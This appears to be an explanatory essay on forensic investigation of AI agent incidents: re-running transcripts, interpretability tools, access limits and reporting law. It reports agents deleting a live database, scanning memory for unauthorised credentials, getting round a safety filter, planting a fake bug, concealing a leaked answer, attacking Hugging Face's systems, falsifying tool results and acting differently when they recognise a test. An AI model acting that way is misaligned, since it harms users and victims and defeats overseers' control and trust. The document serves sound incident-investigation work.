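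Re-running an incident is most likely to mislead investigators when a clarification could stop both a confused model and one that knew it was doing wrong. In another case in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to improve an older model's maths, and it often copied in material from the validation set, the problems used to measure progress. It stopped when the harness made it write after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers concluded that it had shown poor judgement and had not been gaming the score. But the model could also tell from the compulsory question that somebody cared about copying, so it might have stopped even if it had known all along that copying was wrong. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators could ask about something unrelated after each turn, or ask about copying while making clear that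 nobody will read the answer.

### Live services and missing models

A re-run needs an environment close to the original. A snapshot of the file system lets the agent open the same migration notes or settings files as they were before the incident, but it can't return a live service to its earlier state. Railway, for example, has changed how it handles deletions since the PocketOS accident, so an agent re-run there today would be using a different system.

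Investigators can replay recorded tool results only while the agent issues the same commands as in the original run. Once it does something different, such as listing the volumes before deleting one, the transcript contains no result for that command. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using a language model to generate the missing result. Järviniemi and colleagues did this for Mythos 5, with a simulator that had no internet access and based its replies on the original transcripts.

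A reply invented by the simulator can decide the outcome. For example, the agent may stop if the simulator labels the volume "production" but go ahead if it leaves the label out. Investigators should identify the look-ups most likely to matter and fix the replies in advance, using the service's actual settings if they are known. Otherwise, they can run one batch for each possibility.

The mailbox simulator in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* avoids some of this by using fixed rules, rather than a model, to determine whether a tool call takes effect. Differences between batches then can't come from the simulator's changing replies. Writing these rules is feasible for a mailbox or a small database, but much harder for the open internet.

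Restoring the transcript exactly can also carry over its errors. The harness's original summary of Mythos 5's work described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this language in every run, including those without clarifications. This makes the model's persistence more striking, but it also means their baseline doesn't measure how often the original context would have led to an attack.

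However good their simulator is, investigators need the model involved in the incident, because even a closely related newer version can behave very differently. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a third party in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. If the provider had withdrawn Mythos 5, re-runs on Mythos 5.1 would make the behavior look very rare. Providers can keep retired models available for investigations, and anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can run it indefinitely.

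### A model that notices the test

A model that recognises a re-run as artificial may behave differently. Aditya and Gerson distinguish noticing that a setting is artificial from working out what the test is for. A model that has done only the first has no clear strategy for passing. In the funding-pitch case, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test. Investigators can make the same comparison in their own re-runs. If the rate of the behaviour they are studying differs, they can leave out the re-runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test.

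Checking a model's reasoning for suspicion of a test works only if the model writes its suspicion down. In the broader AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When researchers later asked what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified alignment as at least part of the purpose. The question may have prompted the guess, but the 2% figure is not good evidence that the model was unaware in the other 98% of runs.

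A model that believes it is in a simulation may take harmful actions more freely because it thinks nobody involved is real, or it may hold back because it thinks somebody is judging its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it so often recognised the simulation. In 89% of runs in the broader evaluation, it stated that its tool results were fabricated. The concern looks modest for Mythos 5, which in only 9% of the incident re-runs considered whether its tool results were simulated.

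### A tendency and a single run

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work on agents, which identified the randomness of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Re-runs measure what a model tends to do from a given point, but the investigation is about one run, which may have been unusual.

If the agent never deleted the volume in 100 re-runs, the underlying rate of deletion could still be as high as about 4%. A company that runs the agent thousands of times a week should expect events that rare. Investigators who get this result should restart the agent closer to the deletion, keeping more of its original reasoning, until it deletes the volume often enough for them to detect a change in the rate.

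Investigators can also use the agent's original reasoning to tell which re-runs the incident resembles. Suppose that in 36 of the 40 re-runs that ended in deletion, the agent wrote that the volume was left over from testing. In the other four, it wrote that the data was live and that deleting it was the quickest fix. Going by the counts alone, the incident looks like a mistake, but if its transcript contains the second kind of statement, it belongs with the four. If nobody kept the reasoning, investigators can report that most deletions from that point seem to be mistakes, but they can't rule out that this one was misalignment.

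## Evidence from inside the model

Investigators who have the model's weights can examine the run that did the damage, rather than rely on re-runs that vary at random. The randomness comes from how the model picks each token, and the transcript records every pick, so running the transcript back through the model reproduces the original internal activity almost exactly. That activity may show that the agent represented a fact it never wrote down, for instance that orders-copy was live.

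Reading the activity also adds nothing to the context, so it can't prompt a thought the way a question can.

### Replaying the transcript

Investigators start by rebuilding the exact context, including the system prompt and the raw chain of thought, because a missing paragraph can change the model's internal activity at every later token. They then run the model on this text without generating new text. At each token, every layer of the network produces a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and the investigators save the vectors from the relevant tokens. For orders-copy, those are the tokens in the migration notes' line about the checkout page and the last token before the deletion command.

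A probe is the simplest way to interpret these numbers. The investigators write many pairs of contexts that differ only in whether a database is live, average the activity over each group, and subtract one average from the other:

d = mean(h | live) − mean(h | not live)

Here h is the vector at a chosen layer and token. The dot product d · h measures how far the activity in the incident points in the direction of the difference, d. Investigators have to choose the concept first, so if the agent deleted the database for a reason nobody thought of, a probe for "live" won't reveal it.

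Researchers can use features to find concepts that nobody chose in advance. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions drawn from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Anthropic used a set of about 3 million features for its Claude Opus 4.5 system card.

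Another tool, the activation verbaliser, is a version of the model that researchers have trained to describe the model's internal activity at one token. The description can include invented details, so in its Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gives most weight to concepts that recur, especially across several tokens.

To find out whether a fact mattered, investigators have to alter the model's internal activity. They can add a direction to it (steering), remove one (ablation) or swap one for another. They then let the model continue many times, as in a counterfactual re-run, but they keep the text the same. If removing the "live" direction makes deletions more common, that fact probably had some influence on the agent. Altering the activity can change a model's behaviour whatever the direction means, so investigators need a control. Anthropic steered with irrelevant contrasts,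 such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

### The made-up search results

Anthropic relied partly on features inside the model to conclude that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 had treated planted search results as a prompt injection. The model had looked up research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. An automated auditor playing the search tool returned invented reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model's instructions said that the user wouldn't see the raw results. The model ignored the reports and described encouraging progress in the field, using what it knew from training.

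Anthropic found that a feature for prompt injections was active while the model read the reports. A feature for ignoring such attacks became active before the reply and stayed active. These findings support the innocent explanation. But a feature labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active, and one for fake explanations became active during the reply. Anthropic concluded that the model had represented its own silence as a form of concealment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts the episode among its benign cases, which fits the evidence about prompt injections better than the evidence of concealment. The two are compatible, because a model can correctly reject a planted story and still represent that it is keeping something from the user.

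Anthropic also collected behavioural evidence by having the model continue the transcript in the user's voice or write an outsider's analysis of it. In these continuations, the model often identified the reports as fake or as an attack, and in 12 of 30 analyses it said that the reply could count as uncooperative or deceptive. Their agreement with the features is useful, but only the features come from the moment of the reply, while an analysis written afterwards shows what the model can recognise in a finished transcript.

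The explanation that training caused the behaviour is less certain. Anthropic saw a similar combination of features in other training transcripts, including one where the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. It does not report suppressing the features to test whether the model would then mention the reports.

### Mythos Preview's shortcuts

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit, but it had no signing credentials. When the model said so, the user objected that it had done this before. The model then searched the file system for tokens and finally tried to extract them from the live memory of the program supervising it. The PocketOS agent had also searched for a credential that nobody had given it.

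A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected the running programs, and it strengthened during the memory scan. The verbaliser produced phrases such as "a secret exfiltration mechanism". Anthropic concluded that the model had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but found no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong, which misalignment would require.

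Anthropic then altered a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" and resampled the session. The model searched less for credentials when the feature was weakened, because it kept to ordinary methods, and also when the feature was strengthened, because it stopped and refused. Anthropic suggests that a little activity in this feature makes a forbidden idea more prominent, while a lot triggers a refusal. The feature evidently affects behaviour, but the representation of risk may have helped to suggest the act, so "it knew the risk and went ahead" is too simple a description.

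It is even less certain why the model persisted. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback were active, and Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to satisfy the user outweighed its assessment of the risk. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* repeats this explanation as what "a closer look suggests". The evidence for it in this session is the active features and the model's visible persistence.

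Anthropic has stronger evidence about destructive actions in general, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked to delete or changing a production database in response to a question. It cut off real transcripts just before the destructive act, then altered the model's internal activity as it continued. Adding patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Adding patterns for frustration, paranoia, or traits such as caution had the opposite effect. In unaltered transcripts, the positive patterns were also more active before destructive acts than before comparable moments when the model stopped to think.

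Here the readings, the alterations and the behaviour are all consistent, but the finding is about whether the model stops to think, not what it knows.

Readings at different steps can also separate an accident from what the model does afterwards. In another session, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. Anthropic found no worrying features active during the search and judged it a genuine accident. Once the answer was visible, features for cheating and for having privileged information became active. The model submitted the leaked number with a widened margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

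Anyone could establish the concealment from that sentence alone. The internal evidence adds most about the original search, but there it consists of features being absent, which can happen for mundane reasons. For example, when the model deleted a test file that its own fix had broken, its text never mentioned grading. The verbaliser's output mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, yet Anthropic found no active feature for it and suspects that its set of features was too small to include one. Anthropic didn't test whether this hidden concern with grading affected the deletion.

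### Words the model was ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a tool that turns activity into a ranked list of words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens measures what a small nudge to the activity at one layer does to the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

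J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. Investigators multiply the activity from an incident by J_ℓ, then apply the model's usual output step. This ranks every token in the model's vocabulary by how strongly that activity disposes the model to output it, now or later. Averaging over many prompts identifies concepts the model could express in words, even if it is not about to.

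In one test, a model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which requires identifying the animal first. The word "spider" appeared in the lens although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

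Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to Opus 4.5's made-up search summary. The lens's top words within the invented reports included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which supports the earlier reading with a different tool. In another session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared in the lens as the model wrote that it would "add" something, before its own text contained any word suggesting deception. This timing is useful to an investigator because it indicates that the model recognized the deception before acting.

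The researchers altered the model's internal activity during the blackmail test, in which an assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Without the changes, Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed nobody in 180 runs and wrote that it was in a test in 71% of them. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The 95% ranges for the two blackmail rates are about 0–2% and 4–12%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the runs came from only six prompts. In some runs, recognising the test had kept the model from attempting blackmail. In most of the altered runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

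### Readings checked against a known answer

Researchers can test these tools on models whose hidden aims they already know. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's replies to simple questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words. Neither word appeared there when the lens was used on a version without the hidden aim.

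The result is clear, but the researchers knew the aim and counted the words that matched it. Most of the other words on the list were ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant", so an investigator who didn't know what to look for might have overlooked "reward".

A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words like "secretly" and "trick" were common in the lens output at the start of its replies and almost absent in that of a clean version. But they were already common earlier in training, when the model had read documents describing such cheating but not yet practised it. The documents may have made the model inclined to cheat, or just made the topic more prominent.

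Anthropic ran a check closer to incident work. In simulated audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some sign that it took the situation for a test, and in most of these cases the model hadn't written this down. In everyday coding sessions, where there was no test to notice, the verbaliser gave such signs in 7 of about 2,700 turns. That false-alarm rate of about 0.3% is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that it could be higher in high-stakes sessions, which are the ones investigators care about. The check also doesn't measure how often the verbaliser misses real awareness. A probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

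### What altering the activity can settle

An agent can represent a fact without using it, which is a common objection to all this evidence. The right way to test whether the agent uses the fact is to alter the activity that represents it, and an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why this is necessary. They gave a model a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the model had to do with the passage. They then replaced Spanish with French in the model's activity. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only the first task depended on what the lens had found, and the lens readings alone would not have revealed this difference.

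A change in behaviour is therefore good evidence that the model used the information, but the lack of a change is poor evidence that it didn't. The model must have used information about the passage's language to continue in Spanish, presumably through another representation that the swap didn't change. Likewise, if investigators remove the "live" direction and deletions stay as common as before, the agent may still have been using the fact.

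Another objection is that a feature's label is somebody's interpretation. Investigators can test a label by altering the feature, if the label predicts specific changes in the model's answers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" inside the model, its answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match, which would be unlikely if the labels were wrong. Such swaps gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, and worked best for countries.

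Features labeled as attitudes are harder to interpret. In Mythos Preview, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated when the model needed to delete files, lacked a deletion tool because of a bug, and decided to empty them instead. In Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that a "fraud/deception" feature often activated when the model had to play a human character, even in harmless practice conversations. An investigator who found either feature active before a deletion could easily infer too much from it.

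Altering a model's internals does least to answer the objection that a tool may detect a topic rather than a belief. Removing everything related to live databases from those internals might change an agent's behaviour whether it believed that orders-copy was live, doubted it, or had only been reading about live databases. In a real case, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model then planned to have the user add the setting at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic reconciles these findings by concluding that the features reflected the model getting around a check, and did not show that it thought this was wrong.

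The same gap affects what Anthropic reported about Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its interpretability work indicates Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. This can't settle what Mythos 5 believed when it published its package on PyPI, because a model could represent an attack as a transgression and still believe the victim is part of an exercise.

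Separating topic from belief takes contexts in which the two come apart. Before trusting a probe for whether a database is live, investigators could try it on cases like these:

| What the agent has read | Score if the probe detects the belief | Score if it detects the topic |
|---|---|---|
| "orders-copy serves the live checkout page" | High | High |
| "orders-copy no longer serves the live checkout page" | Low | High |
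| A list of customer payments arriving in orders-copy, with no mention of "live" or "checkout" | High, if the agent draws the inference | Low |
| Nothing about orders-copy | Low | Low |

A probe that scores the second case as high as the first is useless for this purpose, no matter how well it did on its training examples. In the third case, investigators need to ask separate copies of the agent a follow-up question, because a low score could mean either that the probe failed or that the agent never drew the inference.

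The last objection is that usually only the developer can use these methods. Altering the model's internal activity is even harder for outsiders, because it requires running a modified copy of the model. Outsiders can at least check the methods on open models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does by reproducing a small example of the Jacobian lens. For a closed model, the developer runs the replay and also chooses which episodes, features and passages to publish. Replaying the PocketOS deletion would require both the unpublished transcript and Anthropic's weights for Claude Opus 4.6.

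## What can be established with limited access

Few people who investigate an incident have both the full transcript and the model's weights. A company an agent broke into may have only its own server logs. A customer has the transcript its harness saved, usually without the raw reasoning. Researchers invited by a developer may be able to read the raw reasoning but not run the model. The developer can have the full transcript, the raw reasoning and the weights, if it kept them.

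Investigators who have more access in one respect can have less in another. A customer can usually re-run the model it was using, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't re-run the model behind most of the attack.

### A victim with only its own logs

Hugging Face described the attack on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The attacker then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. It also correctly inferred that an autonomous agent system had run the attack.

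The agents came from OpenAI's own test, and their instructions set limits, but Hugging Face couldn't identify the model from the logs. It wrongly suggested that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open one without any, and that in both cases no usage policy had restrained the attacker.

A victim can't see what the agent's user intended, so it can't tell whether the agent was misaligned. On 16 July, the logs were consistent with a criminal telling an agent to rob Hugging Face, in which case the agent would have been doing what its user wanted. They were also consistent with an agent that mistook its target for a simulation. Someone had to read the agents' instructions and reasoning to rule out either explanation.

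Logged actions give some evidence of what an agent understood. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical report, noticed that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service with the setting DryRun=True, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The pattern is decent evidence that the agent could tell destructive requests from harmless ones. It is weaker evidence of the agent's motives, because a dry run can also reveal whether an account has permission for an action, which an attacker planning to do damage later would want to know.

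The technical report appeared on 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward, and in it Hugging Face now offered a motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that, "As far as we were able to infer", the agent was trying to "steal the test solutions". Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions from logs that the agent left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main motive was to learn how the grader worked. An agent opening a private dataset leaves the same log entry whether it wants the solutions or wants to learn how the grader works.

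Hugging Face also had to revise its account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists corrections to the reported length of the attack and the description of the datasets. Anyone who cites a victim's report should therefore give the date of the version they used.

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker by comparing what they knew. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that OpenAI's own agents were responsible for the attack. A victim that suspects an AI agent should send distinctive details, such as account names and times, to the main model providers, because only they can search their transcripts for a match.

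Victims may also have trouble getting AI help with the analysis. Commercial models refused to process Hugging Face's logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters at OpenAI, but OpenAI gave them a version of the model without the filters.

### A customer with the visible transcript

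A customer can make much stronger claims about what was in the agent's context. Crane, for example, could probably answer most of the remaining questions about what the PocketOS agent had read by publishing its transcript.

A customer can often tell from a provider's summary that an agent wrote something, but can rarely establish that it didn't consider something, because the summary may leave out a remark such as "this might be production".

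Re-runs can partly make up for this while the provider still offers the model. A customer who kept the encrypted reasoning blocks may be able to send them back, so that each re-run starts with the agent's original reasoning, even though the customer can't read it. The re-runs can then provide evidence about knowledge in use.

The customer may still not know which motive the agent acted on in the run that did the damage. The customer could ask the provider to check the raw reasoning at one or two specific steps. A provider might agree to this more readily than to releasing the whole record, although the customer would have to trust the provider's answer.

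### Invited investigators without the model

The METR and Redwood investigators could read the agents' raw reasoning, so they could quote agents acknowledging that Hugging Face was off limits. They couldn't test how much that knowledge affected what the agents did, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and even its own researchers couldn't access it.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI, reached on 29 July, covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The visit was planned for two days on the premises but grew to six after OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems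 themselves, but they could request data and interview staff. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running the analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version. Many of the others appear as paraphrases in curly brackets, including the reasoning of the agent that decided to stay out of the attack. This makes the agents' stated beliefs harder to study, because a paraphrase can make a vague remark look like a settled conviction.

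The dates of the available transcripts limited what the investigators could learn about where the agents' beliefs came from. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

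Critics argued that no other industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI controlled the dates, the data and the redactions, and it could decline to invite anyone next time. They thought the company got the good publicity of an outside review without the scrutiny. One critic wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents, and suggested requiring this by law for serious incidents.

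Wijk and colleagues think the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more when they pointed out gaps. The return visits made a large difference. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. A report based on the planned two days would also have missed that agents had successfully falsified some tool results, which the investigators discovered only on their third visit.

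The critics are right that OpenAI had control, and the investigators concede part of the point. They write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Still, the published report contradicts OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked, so OpenAI evidently didn't dictate the findings. It probably had the most influence over which questions the investigators could ask.

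### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic offered METR more access for the investigation of its security-test intrusions. Anthropic describes an initial period of eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and permission for employees to share confidential information with METR. It intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, although an extension formally requires both sides to agree.

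The agreement had already proved useful by the time Anthropic announced it, because the company discovered the transcripts containing its fourth incident while assembling material for METR. Anthropic has also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can read the quoted passages in context, which they can't do for the Hugging Face agents.

Investigators who are allowed to see confidential information may not be allowed to publish it, as METR's other work with Anthropic shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development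 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up.

That assessment is separate from the investigation of the intrusions, and so is a review that METR published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and they expect different terms in future. Terms can evidently change between projects even when the two organisations are the same, so readers need to check each report for them.

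### The questions METR wanted answered

METR had described what a fuller investigation would involve before its report on the attack appeared. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

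In the proposed investigation, investigators would first establish what happened, including how the agents reasoned and whether they deceived anyone. They would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough work, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This could take weeks or months, so METR accepts that a narrower inquiry may be needed to establish basic facts sooner.

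The Hugging Face investigation was one of these narrower inquiries. Wijk and colleagues name three topics from METR's proposal that it left out:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to address it

To answer these questions, the investigators would have needed transcripts from other periods, a working copy of the model and access to training records, which they mostly lacked. OpenAI discussed training in its own report, but checking that report was outside the investigators' remit. They could therefore establish that many agents knew they were breaking the rules, but not whether training had taught the agents that breaking the rules would be rewarded.

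### A developer with the weights

A developer can combine the transcript with re-runs, training records and readings of the model's internal activity. With the training records, it can make claims that nobody else can. Anthropic, for example, found biased reasoning in some training transcripts but no increase in it during training, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding such reasoning.

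This access doesn't guarantee a correct finding, as Anthropic's withdrawn July explanation shows. OpenAI gave up part of its own access when it encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Securing a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators could still have run copies in an isolated environment under close supervision. That may still be possible, because OpenAI encrypted the model and did not announce deleting it.

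### Whether investigators need the weights

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for deep access. It is about audits, which look for problems a system might cause. An auditor with black-box access can only try inputs and observe the outputs, and may never find the inputs that cause harm. Methods that use the weights find such inputs more efficiently. Auditors with the weights can also train a model further to bring out hidden abilities, or look inside it for the cause of a failure. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, training data, and the results of the developer's own tests.

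Investigators who have the transcript of a past incident already have the input that led to the harm, so the argument about finding harmful inputs mostly doesn't apply. They need only black-box access to re-run the model from that input, unless they need to edit the model's reasoning.

The paper's warning that explanations based only on a model's outputs are often unreliable carries over much better, as the false account of carrying the 1 showed. But investigators of an incident usually address this problem by running an experiment, which may not require the weights. With Mythos 5, Anthropic got better evidence from re-runs than from readings of the model's internal activity. The weights are most useful for finding out whether an agent represented a fact that it never wrote down.

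In the paper's terms, the Hugging Face investigators had extensive outside-the-box access but not even black-box access to the main model. The paper also predates the widespread use of models that reason at length before acting, so it barely covers the raw reasoning that is now central to these investigations. For most incidents, the next thing to ask for after the transcript is the ability to run the exact model, and access to its internals can usually come later.

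### What the law requires

Current law does little to help victims get any of this. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, for at least six months. Under this year's amendments, this duty applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The duty would usually not cover a general coding agent. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before altering a system after a serious incident in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

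Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission can demand documents from these developers and, if those are insufficient, access to the model. These powers belong to the regulator, so a company that has lost its data can't use them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state after discovering it. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The duty to report may therefore depend on whether the model was being deceptive, which investigators may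 not know within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

Neither state's law gives victims a right to the transcript. To get it, they have to rely on the developer's cooperation, a contract or a court.

### Wording a finding

Suppose a shop owns orders-copy, the invented database from earlier, and an agent used by an outside contractor deleted it. The migration notes described the database as live. The table uses invented results to show what each party could responsibly write.

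| Who is reporting | Wording the evidence could support |
|---|---|
| The shop, with its own logs | "The contractor's account opened the migration notes at 14:02 and deleted orders-copy at 14:31. We don't know whether the model received the text of the notes." |
| The contractor, with the visible transcript | "The line saying that orders-copy was live was in the agent's context when it sent the command. The agent told us that the copy was unused. We have not seen its full reasoning." |
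| An invited investigator, with raw reasoning but no model | "At step 40, the agent wrote that orders-copy served the checkout page. We found no later mention of this, and could not test whether it affected the deletion." |
| The developer, with the weights | "Our probe indicated that the model represented orders-copy as live just before the deletion. When we weakened that representation, deletions rose from 40 to 70 in 100 re-runs." |

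None of these sentences uses "knew" on its own. A report that needs the word should specify what the agent knew and at which step, as in "At step 40, the agent knew that the database was live." That sentence alone wouldn't support a finding of misalignment.

Investigators need to take the most care with negative findings. If they find no mention of the risk in the reasoning summary, they should report that rather than conclude that the agent was unaware of the risk. If they searched many transcripts, they should also report how many, how they chose them, and how often their search method misses relevant passages.

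Investigators should report who selected the records and who could remove passages before publication. They should also attribute any claim they had to take on trust. Wijk and colleagues do this well. They write that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, and add that they noticed no evidence of redaction themselves.
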